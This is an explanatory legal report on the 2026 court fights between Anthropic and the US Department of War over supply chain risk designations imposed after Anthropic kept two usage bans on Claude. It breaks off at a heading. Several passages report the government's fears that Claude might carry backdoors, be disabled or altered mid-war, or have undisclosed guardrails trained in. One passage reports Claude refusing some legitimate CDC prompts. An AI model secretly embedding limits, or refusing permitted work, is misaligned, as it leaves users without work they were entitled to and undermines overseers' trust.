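# Judicial Review of Government Pressure on AI Developers' Safety Design Choices

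## What is the dispute over AI safety restrictions, and what do courts decide in it?

Safety restrictions are limits that an AI developer places on a model's use or behaviour through training, monitoring software or contracts. Governments sometimes press developers to remove, weaken or add such limits. They may do it as customers, by making a contract depend on the change, or as authorities, by issuing orders and penalties. A developer that thinks the government has broken the law can sue, and judges then examine whether the government acted lawfully, a process called judicial review.

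The main example is a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude family of models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense ("the Department") now calls itself the Department of War, the name used in the court papers. It responded to the refusal by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from certain contracts. The Department made two such designations on the same day under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In August a federal trial court in California struck down the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("section 3252"), a defence procurement law. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the one made under 41 U.S.C.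 § 4713 ("section 4713"), part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains.

### Where a developer can restrict a model

Much of the disagreement between the courts comes from the technical question of where in the product a restriction sits. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude.

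The deepest layer of restrictions is set in training, before anyone uses the model. Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour with "alignment" techniques, which make it follow human values and intentions more reliably. A restriction of this kind is part of the model and stays with it wherever it is used. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas gave examples: Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as weighing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

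While the model is running, real-time safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and in some cases they intervene. The usage policy is a set of contract terms in which the customer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes. Signing it does not change the software. If the customer breaks the terms, the developer has to discover the breach before it can use whatever remedies the contract gives.

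Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, instead of the commercial version, and had accessed it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov has only some of the commercial version's protections. Its monitoring tool records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot affect what the model does. Its usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. The policy had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

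Those two bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see how the Department used the model. Its role in deployment ended when it delivered the model to the Department or to a main contractor. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not then access the model, alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. It also could not send out a patch. Changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one, and the Department and the cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

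If the Department had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic could have complained of a breach of contract, assuming it ever found out, but it could not have shut the system off.

The dispute also involves restrictions trained into the model, and the two courts emphasized different things about them. Katsas also called the disputed limits contractual prohibitions, but he stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that such restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin examined one such refusal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency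 suspected malice or even negligence. The incident is weak evidence of sabotage, but stronger evidence that a customer may not discover a trained-in limit until the model refuses a request.

### From a contract to two designations

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the Department. The two bans were in force throughout, and Lin found that the Department had not then seen the usage restrictions as a sign of a security risk.

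The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" term, which would let the Department and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Starting on December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

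On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Department contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under a heading that favored "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". The dispute was also becoming public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he spoke to the *New York Times* on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

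Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended, and the government does not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. Then he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's affiliates and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted.

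At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Department to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin explained in her first ruling, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that these orders meant the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

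Agencies began to comply that same Friday. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Other agencies followed, including the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security.

The formal findings came afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the section 3252 designation on March 3. The section 4713 papers are also dated March 3, but Anthropic (2026) states in its opening brief to the appeals court that the notice arrived on March 4 and the determination itself only on March 19. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when he wrote to Amodei, apparently attaching new contract language, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Department's Chief Information Officer gave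 its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9.

### What each side was defending

Anthropic had a separate argument for each ban. The D.C. Circuit described lethal autonomous warfare as Claude itself identifying a military target, determining that the criteria for engaging it are met, and launching the strike. Amodei objected that Claude could not yet do this reliably and that a mistake could be grave. His objection to mass surveillance had more to do with the law. He wrote to the Department that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would still allow the uses that worried him. Claude might also gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei presented these concerns as a manufacturer's knowledge of how its models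 fail, not as an attempt to second-guess military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The company also objected on principle, maintaining that giving up the limits would go against its founding purpose.

The Department argues that military decisions belong to an elected President and the people he appoints, within the limits that statutes and the Constitution already set. In its view, a company that adds its own limits gains what Hegseth called "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Department also worries that someone has to interpret a phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare", possibly in the middle of an operation. Michael declared that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. He also reported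 that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The two courts read that last episode differently. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Judge Lin pointed out that before the Department took any action, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use. Lin also noted that Michael had identified nothing the company did to stop it.

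The government also questioned whether it could trust Anthropic. In his memorandum, Michael described Claude as a black box controlled by "a hostile party", one that might contain backdoors and that Anthropic might disable or alter during a war. He also wrote that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had helped raise the risk, a statement that mattered a great deal in the California case. The government later retreated from the claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. But it still feared that Anthropic might build its moral and policy judgments into a future model before delivery without telling anyone. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported the same concern about undisclosed guardrails in its coverage of the July 30 hearing.

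The concern that a model could arrive with a hidden limit is a stronger argument than the concern about a remote shutdown. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, which rules out a remote shutdown but not a limit built in beforehand. Only testing before deployment could address that concern, and Lin observed that the Department's papers never discussed why its own testing would fall short.

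### What a court decides

In judicial review, courts decide whether an official acted legally. They check whether he had the power he used, followed the steps the statute requires, gave reasons that the evidence supports, and respected the Constitution. Legality doesn't depend on whether a decision was sensible, so none of the judges had to say whether Claude should help choose targets, or whether the Department was wise to quarrel with a supplier it had praised.

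Anthropic therefore could not win the contract it wanted by suing. Lin's March order did not require the Department to use Claude and left it free to switch to other providers by lawful means. The Department's victory in Washington is also limited, because a ruling that Hegseth stayed within his authority does not establish that the two bans were unreasonable.

A few terms recur in both cases. The administrative record is the file of material on which an agency based its decision, and a judge reviewing the decision works mainly from that file. Reasons given later carry less weight. For example, the government's lawyers relied on a leaked internal memo in which Amodei attacked the Department, but their own index lists the article that published it under March 4, the day after the designation. For constitutional claims, Lin could also consider evidence outside the record. An injunction is a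 court order to do or stop doing something, and a preliminary injunction lasts only while the case goes on. A stay suspends a decision while a court reviews it. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, which a judge may give when the two sides have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. Appeals courts normally sit in panels of three, and a party that loses can ask for rehearing en banc, in which the full court considers the case again.

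| | The California case | The D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington (Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao) |
| Under challenge | The two February 27 directives and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Early ruling | March 26: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | April 8: court refuses a stay |
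| Main ruling | August 27: summary judgment for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: judgment for the Department, 2 to 1 (Henderson dissenting) |

The early rulings carry less weight than the later ones. When the appeals court refused the stay, it compared the harm each side would suffer while the case continued, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). As a result, one designation was in force for the next several months while the other was blocked.

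The main rulings are harder to reconcile. Different statutes explain part of the difference, but the courts also disagreed on whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and whether it had given the company a fair process. For now, the Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from Department work, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* on the day of the Washington decision.

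Either result could still change. The government appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. The government was also expected to appeal the August judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic petitioned for rehearing en banc on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

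## What powers can the US government use against a developer that keeps its restrictions?

The Department did not need either designation to stop buying Claude. An agency that dislikes a developer's restrictions can buy from another company, and both sides in the litigation accept that. It can also end a contract early, shut the company out of federal contracting for a time, or exclude it under section 3252 or section 4713. These powers grow harsher in roughly that order, but the supplier's protections do not grow with them. A company facing debarment has a better right to be heard than one facing a section 3252 designation. (Using the Defense Production Act would be the reverse of exclusion.)

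### Buying elsewhere or ending the contract

The usual authority for the government's freedom to choose its suppliers is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.*, a 1940 Supreme Court decision. Steel producers had challenged the minimum wages that the Secretary of Labor required government suppliers to pay. The Court threw out their suit, reasoning that the government, like a private buyer, may decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Judge Lin cited the case in her August order and called the Department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

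An agency can use this freedom with little procedure. It must follow the statutes on competition when it buys, but it does not have to find that the company it passes over is dangerous or untrustworthy. The effect is also narrow, because one agency's choice does not bind other agencies or private customers. This was a practical option for the Department, as Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that it "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

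Lin noted, though, that quiet purchasing decisions can have the same effect as a much harsher measure. The Department could have enforced Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. A company that lost business that way would struggle to prove why.

The government can go further and end an existing contract. Standard clauses in most federal contracts let an agency stop the work for its own convenience. The agency then pays for the work already done, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. Termination for default is more damaging to the contractor, but it requires a failure to perform. Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term would have been hard to describe as a default, since its two bans had been in the usage policy from the start. Either kind of termination affects only that contract, and the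 company can compete for the next one.

Accounts differ on whether the government ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports in its summary of the D.C. Circuit case that the Department cancelled its contracts after the designation. But the government's lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. She attributed that to her preliminary injunction.

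The Department argued that these ordinary powers were not enough, because Anthropic could return as a subcontractor inside another company's product. Simply deciding not to buy from Anthropic does leave that gap. But Lin found that Michael's memorandum did not mention the concern, and she noted that the debarment rules already cover subcontractors.

### Suspension and debarment

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, lets an agency debar or suspend a company it considers an irresponsible supplier. Debarment excludes the company from new contracts for a set period, generally no more than three years. Suspension excludes it temporarily during an investigation or legal proceeding. Both apply across the executive branch, so one agency's decision can also block new contracts with the others. Contracts already under way can usually continue.

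An agency needs a cause to exclude a company, such as fraud, a serious breach of contract, or other conduct that casts doubt on the company's honesty or reliability. The regulation allows exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish. The agency gives the company its reasons in writing, and the company can contest them, normally within 30 days. If important facts are in dispute, the agency may have to hold a hearing.

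Debarment also restricts subcontracts. Under the rule that Lin quoted, a contractor may not give a debarred or suspended company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason. The rule applies as soon as an agency proposes debarment. It does not cover commercial off-the-shelf items, which matters for a product as widely sold as Claude.

The Department did not take this route with Anthropic, and it is not obvious what cause it could have given. A developer that openly refuses a new contract term has not deceived anyone or broken a promise. Lin thought the protections in the debarment rules would mean little if the Secretary could use a supply chain designation against any supplier he found too difficult to trust.

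### Two supply chain laws

Congress passed the first supply chain law in 2010, as part of the defence authorization act for 2011. A Senate report quoted in Lin's order expressed concern that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Department open to attack, including through counterfeit parts and malicious code that suppliers might introduce. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In August 2018 Congress wrote the power into title 10 of the US Code, where it is now section 3252.

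Four months later Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which contains section 4713. The Act gave agency heads across the government a power similar to that in the older law, which protected only the Department's most sensitive systems. It also relied on a council whose duties include recommending security standards and setting criteria for agencies to share information about risky suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, regards the Act as a defence against foreign cyber espionage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the September ruling turned the Act into a means of pressuring suppliers.

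The table compares the text of section 3252, from the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, with the text of section 4713, from the U.S. Code chapter on public contracts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of supply chain risk | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into, or "otherwise subvert" a system, in order to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or degrade its use | The risk that "any person" may sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into, extract data from, or "otherwise manipulate" a product, in order to spy on it or to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use or the information on it |
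| Who may decide | The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force | The head of an executive agency, who may delegate only to very senior officials |
| Consultation | Procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation from the chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, finding a significant risk; consultation with the chief information security officer |
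| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk | The same, plus a statement of which purchase or class of purchases the decision covers |
| "Less intrusive measures" | A written finding that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None required | Notice of the recommendation and, where security allows, the reasons; 30 days to respond |
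| Reports to Congress | Notice before acting, including which milder measures the agency considered and why they would not do | The same, to a wider group of committees and leaders, plus a report at least once a year |
| Urgent cases | No shortcut | The agency may act first, then give notice and consider the supplier's response as soon as practicable |
| Contracts covered | Purchases for national security systems that involve supply chain requirements | Purchases of almost any information technology, including cloud services, that involve supply chain requirements or checks |
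| Expiry | None | December 31, 2033 |

The most disputed difference is in the first row. Under section 3252 the danger has to come from an "adversary", which Congress did not define there, while under section 4713 it can come from "any person". Congress wrote both versions into the code within a few months of each other and chose different words, which helps the government. Anthropic's side can answer that the definitions share most of their verbs, and that "sabotage" is an odd word for a limit the supplier announces in advance. The two courts disagreed about how much hostility or secrecy each definition requires.

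Two smaller changes also broaden the 2018 law. "Manipulate" can describe an act with no bad purpose more easily than "subvert" can, and the risk no longer has to involve making a system work worse. But Congress barred agencies from using section 4713 to exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned. Congress seems to have expected foreign companies to be the usual targets, but wanted agencies to find a reason beyond nationality.

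Section 3252 also covers much less technology than section 4713. It applies only to national security systems, which are those used, for example, in intelligence, in commanding military forces, or in equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Routine payroll software falls outside that definition, but section 4713 can cover it. Section 3252 could therefore support only part of the March 5 removal order, which covered all of the Department's systems and networks and all its contracts with the defence industry.

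### How much procedure the laws require

Until December 2024, the Secretary needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials to use section 3252, based on a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment also had to agree. Congress then removed those requirements and a limit on delegating the decision, leaving only a duty to consult relevant officials.

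The Department's own regulation still required the joint recommendation and the intelligence assessment. Hegseth had a joint recommendation, but the assessment behind it came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael said his office had taken over risk assessments for AI after reorganizations in 2025. Lin ruled that relying on his assessment breached the regulation, because the Department had not amended it.

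Lin also found that the Department had not properly considered milder measures. Hegseth's six identical notices to congressional committees discussed no alternative to exclusion. The government argued that its procedural errors were harmless, but Lin disagreed because the missing steps might have changed Hegseth's mind or prompted Congress to act. These internal checks matter especially under section 3252 because the statute gives the supplier no chance to correct a mistake before the decision.

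Section 4713 gives the supplier a chance to respond before it is excluded, but an agency head can postpone that chance by finding that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency then has 60 days from its decision to carry out the exclusion, and it must tell Congress within seven days of doing so. Afterwards, it must consider the supplier's response and make any appropriate changes. The supplier may therefore lose business before it can respond.

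### Was Anthropic the first US company?

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Anthropic was the first US company to be "publicly" designated a supply chain risk. The word "publicly" matters because section 3252 lets the Department limit disclosure of its reasons. When it does, it tells other parties only what they need to know to carry out the exclusion, so a company could lose a subcontract without learning why.

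A secret designation is less likely under section 4713, because the agency must eventually notify the supplier, but the findings and the notice to Congress can be classified. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, described the 2018 law as "rarely used" and contrasted it with winding down a contract through ordinary channels. So the claim that no US company had ever been designated holds for public designations, but nobody outside the government can confirm that there were no secret ones.

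### One product, three customers

Suppose a cloud firm builds a document-search tool on Claude and sells it to a weapons programme in the Department, a civilian agency and a private bank. The weapons programme runs the tool inside a national security system. Both government contracts contain supply chain requirements, and Anthropic is the cloud firm's subcontractor on both.

| Power | Weapons programme | Civilian agency | Private bank |
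|---|---|---|---|
| Buying elsewhere or ending the contract | Yes, if the Department chooses | Yes, if the agency chooses | No |
| Debarring Anthropic | New subcontracts over $45,000, unless Claude counts as off-the-shelf | The same | No |
| Section 3252 | Yes | No | No |
| Section 4713, used by the Department | Yes | No | No |
| Section 4713, used by the civilian agency | No | Yes | No |

The result for the weapons programme depends heavily on whether Anthropic is a formal subcontractor. Both supply chain laws let an agency tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor, but many firms use Claude under a general commercial licence. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, in the California case, the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation would not apply where Anthropic was not a formal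 subcontractor for the work in question. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Department of War could still tell the cloud firm that it did not want Claude used that way, but it would need authority other than the designation.

A designation that the Department makes for its own purchases does not affect the civilian agency's contract. To exclude Anthropic from the whole government under the 2018 Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense would each have to issue an exclusion order, as Lawfare explained. They would first need to complete an interagency process and give Anthropic 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Lawfare found no sign that they had done so before Trump told every agency to stop using Claude, and it concluded that his directive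 had no apparent basis in statute. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out the directive, but on other grounds. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his powers, because the company had not shown that he lacked any constitutional authority for the directive.

None of the powers in the table applies to the bank. Hegseth's February 27 ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would still have affected it, because the cloud firm would have had to remove Claude from the bank's tool or give up its work for the Department. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban. By then, several law firms had alerted clients to the possible scope of the government's actions, and some had suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

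## Which government acts can a court review, and which court?

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress reserved challenges to section 4713 for a single court and made no such rule for section 3252. Anthropic gives this reason in a footnote to its *Petition for Review* (2026) and adds that the notices under the two sections arrived at the same time. Under 41 U.S.C. § 1327, a supplier that receives notice of a "covered procurement action" has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review an action taken under section 4713. Covered procurement actions include refusing to contract with a supplier or telling another contractor not to use it. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court, where most suits against federal agencies begin. Federal law usually lets plaintiffs sue an agency in their own home district, which for Anthropic was Northern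 California. The company also challenged the February 27 posts by Trump and Hegseth there.

This arrangement gives the government some influence over where it has to defend itself. If the Department had relied on section 4713 alone, no trial judge could have reviewed the designation. An appeals court hears no witnesses, so the judges in Washington had to ask for written arguments on the technical question of whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery. Any appeal from Lin's ruling goes instead to the Ninth Circuit. Neither appeals court has to follow the other, and only the Supreme Court could settle a disagreement between them.

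The D.C. Circuit was at first unsure whether it could hear the case. A finding that a supplier is a risk authorizes the Department to exclude it, but the finding alone might not exclude anyone. When the court refused a stay in April, it told both sides to address whether the Department had yet taken or directed any specific covered action. Anthropic could point to the notice, in which the Department said it would take every action the statute allows. The government also suggested that section 1327 left the court no power to grant a stay, but the judges did not need to decide that. In September they rejected Anthropic's petitions on the merits, which a federal court may do only if it has jurisdiction.

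Anthropic filed a second petition after the Department reaffirmed the designation on June 3. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) called it a "protective petition". It is evidently No. 26-1162, which the D.C. Circuit joined to the original case on June 24, and it challenges the Department's refusal to withdraw the existing designation. Lawyers file protective petitions as a precaution. The judges might have decided that the March notice was not yet reviewable because the Department still had to consider Anthropic's response. Anthropic would then have needed a timely challenge to the June decision, and the 60-day deadline for filing one would have passed in early August, well before the court ruled.

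### The limit on review in section 3252

Section 3252 has its own obstacle. If the Secretary limits disclosure of the reasons for a designation, no federal court may review an action he takes "under such authority". Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, argued a week before Anthropic sued that the company could get past this bar in several ways. (Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief on its side.)

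Their simplest argument is that the bar applies only when the government withholds its reasons, and Hegseth had posted his on X. This argument became stronger during the litigation because the government put the entire administrative record on the public docket. The Department did cite the disclosure provision to Lin, but to answer the claim that it had treated Anthropic unfairly.

They also relied on *Webster v. Doe*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a gay CIA employee. The agency had dismissed him under a law that let its Director fire people whenever he thought it advisable. The Court held that judges could not review the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that normally governs suits against agencies. But they could hear his constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly ruled those out. Section 3252 does not mention constitutional claims either.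 But its wording is more restrictive than that of the CIA statute, which did not expressly bar lawsuits.

Endrias and Rozenshtein also argued that an act beyond the Secretary's powers is not "under such authority", so the bar cannot protect it. But a court would then have to decide whether a designation was lawful before deciding whether it could review it, and the bar would protect only lawful designations. The argument is stronger for an order that looks nothing like what the statute allows. They offered a narrower reading too, in which "such authority" means only the power to limit disclosure. No court had interpreted the provision when they wrote. If a Secretary kept his reasons secret from the start, a developer might have little beyond its constitutional claims and lack the evidence to argue them.

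### When a post on X is a final decision

Under the APA, courts generally review only "final agency action". The rule keeps judges from reviewing drafts, proposals and internal arguments. The usual test comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The action must be the "consummation" of the agency's decision-making, and it must determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service had issued an opinion on how an irrigation project should protect two endangered fish species. The agency that ran the project could disregard the opinion, but only at serious legal risk. The Supreme Court held that the opinion was final agency action. A document can therefore have legal consequences without being a direct command.

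Formal designations tend to pass this test. In 2021 the federal trial court in Washington found that the Department's labeling of Luokung, a technology company, as a Chinese military company was final agency action, and temporarily blocked the label. The court gave similar relief to the phone maker Xiaomi.

The February 27 post in which Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic was harder to classify. Lin called the ban a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the target. The ban covered both sales to Anthropic and purchases from it. Amazon and Google, which both do business with the military, supply the computing power Anthropic runs on, and each owns at least a tenth of its stock. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that Congress had to pass a law when the government wanted comparable restrictions on Huawei, the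 Chinese telecommunications company. Section 3252 allows three kinds of action, all limited to the Department's own purchasing.

The government's defence relied on its concession that no statute authorized the ban. Its lawyers argued that because Hegseth had no power to issue such an order, Lin should not assume that he had meant to issue one. According to Parloff (2026), they told her at the July 30 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that the Secretary had no legal authority beyond the procurement actions in the statute and that the boycott was "no longer in case". On this view, the Department's real decision was the much narrower formal designation in March, and the post only announced that the designation was coming.

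It is reasonable to worry about how courts should treat social media, because officials post often and much of what they post is bluster. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* observed that Hegseth's statement seemed to announce a final decision, but that no available information suggested the Department had put it into effect. In April the D.C. Circuit wrote that the Department had not prohibited contractors from using Claude on work for others, although Lin's preliminary injunction was already blocking the ban.

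Lin held that the ban was final. Hegseth was the head of the Department, not a subordinate, and he had written that the ban was "effective immediately" and that the decision was "final." The Department never withdrew it. When Lin considered the preliminary injunction, the Department's lawyers would not agree to an order against the ban and told her that the Department "will take action as needed". Any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the military was in violation from the moment Hegseth posted the ban until her injunction.

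Lin cited *CropLife America v. EPA*, a 2003 D.C. Circuit decision, in support. The Environmental Protection Agency had announced in a press release that it would not consider certain studies on human subjects when evaluating pesticides. The court treated the press release as a binding rule because companies could no longer rely on those studies. She also thought the government's argument would defeat the purpose of judicial review, because if an official's lack of authority made an order unreviewable, courts could not strike down the orders that most clearly broke the law.

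That reasoning doesn't by itself prove that this post had legal consequences. The Department's power to deny future contracts to a company that ignored the post is stronger evidence, as are the law firms' warnings to their clients. A company that depends on military contracts would take a large risk by assuming the Secretary of War didn't mean what he wrote.

In another sentence of the post, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin found it "a close call" whether that directive was also final. Anthropic argued that he had told his staff to make the designation, not to consider whether to make one, and that only paperwork remained. The government replied that nothing legally changed until the formal process was complete. Lin left the question open because she found the designation unlawful either way. The answer could decide the outcome in another case.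 If the post was the decision, the reasons for it should have existed on February 27, but Michael's risk memorandum is dated three days later.

### Challenging an order from the President

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that plaintiffs cannot sue the President under the APA. The statute's definition of an "agency" does not mention the President, and the Court would not assume that Congress meant to include him. Courts have also been extremely reluctant to issue injunctions against a President for his official acts since *Mississippi v. Johnson* (1867).

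Plaintiffs therefore sue the officials who carry out the order. Trump was not a defendant in the California case. When the government objected that a court cannot issue a declaratory judgment against the President, Lin replied that Anthropic was asking her to stop the agencies. The steel companies also sued the official carrying out the order in *Youngstown*, the 1952 case over President Truman's seizure of their mills.

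Anthropic still needed a legal ground for its challenge, and one of its claims was that the directive was ultra vires, or beyond the President's powers, because neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed him to order every agency to stop using one company's technology. *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) was an obstacle to this claim. In that case, Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that the President had approved it based on recommendations that broke the base-closing law. The Supreme Court held that a President does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding his authority under a statute. Otherwise, plaintiffs could turn almost any dispute about a statute into a constitutional case and avoid the rule in *Franklin*.

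Anthropic had cited four statutes on exclusion from federal contracting, but only as examples and not as claims in the suit, and had mentioned Congress's control over spending. Lin held that these "passing references" did not show that the President had clearly exceeded "any background constitutional authority" he might have, but she did not hold that he had any. A developer that built its case around a particular procurement statute might do better.

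The failure did Anthropic little harm in this case because Lin had already found that the directive punished the company for its speech and denied it due process. The constitutional protections for speech and due process apply even when the President acts within his powers.

### The agencies that carried it out

Anthropic had another claim against the agencies under 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), a provision of the APA that forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". Lin reasoned that an agency order carrying out an unconstitutional directive is not authorized by law. She ruled on this ground against the Departments of War, the Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Energy, as well as the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing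 Finance Agency.

The agencies other than the Department of War argued that they had been doing "internal IT housekeeping" and choosing among optional AI models. But they had all dropped the same product within days of one another, most of them within hours of the President's post, and they gave his directive as the reason. That distinguishes their decisions from routine software cancellations, which it would be strange to let courts review. The State Department's instructions were "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and said that this was "[p]er POTUS". Lin wrote that the decisions also affected Anthropic directly, because it lost the agencies as customers and could not seek new business from them.

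The claim failed against five other agencies that had started to comply, because the evidence did not show that their steps were final decisions. These were the Departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NASA. Veterans Affairs is the clearest example, since it had suspended access only "until further guidance is received". The distinction is less clear for Health and Human Services, which had announced that it "will be disabling enterprise Claude", while the Office of Personnel Management, which lost, had announced that it had blocked access.

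The five agencies still lost on due process. That claim rests on the Constitution, so the APA's finality requirement did not apply, and it was enough that the agencies had begun to comply before Anthropic had any notice or chance to respond. Only agencies that had taken no relevant action won on both claims. An agency may therefore avoid section 558(b) by keeping its first steps provisional, but this will not necessarily protect it from a constitutional claim.

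### When the injury is a lost contract

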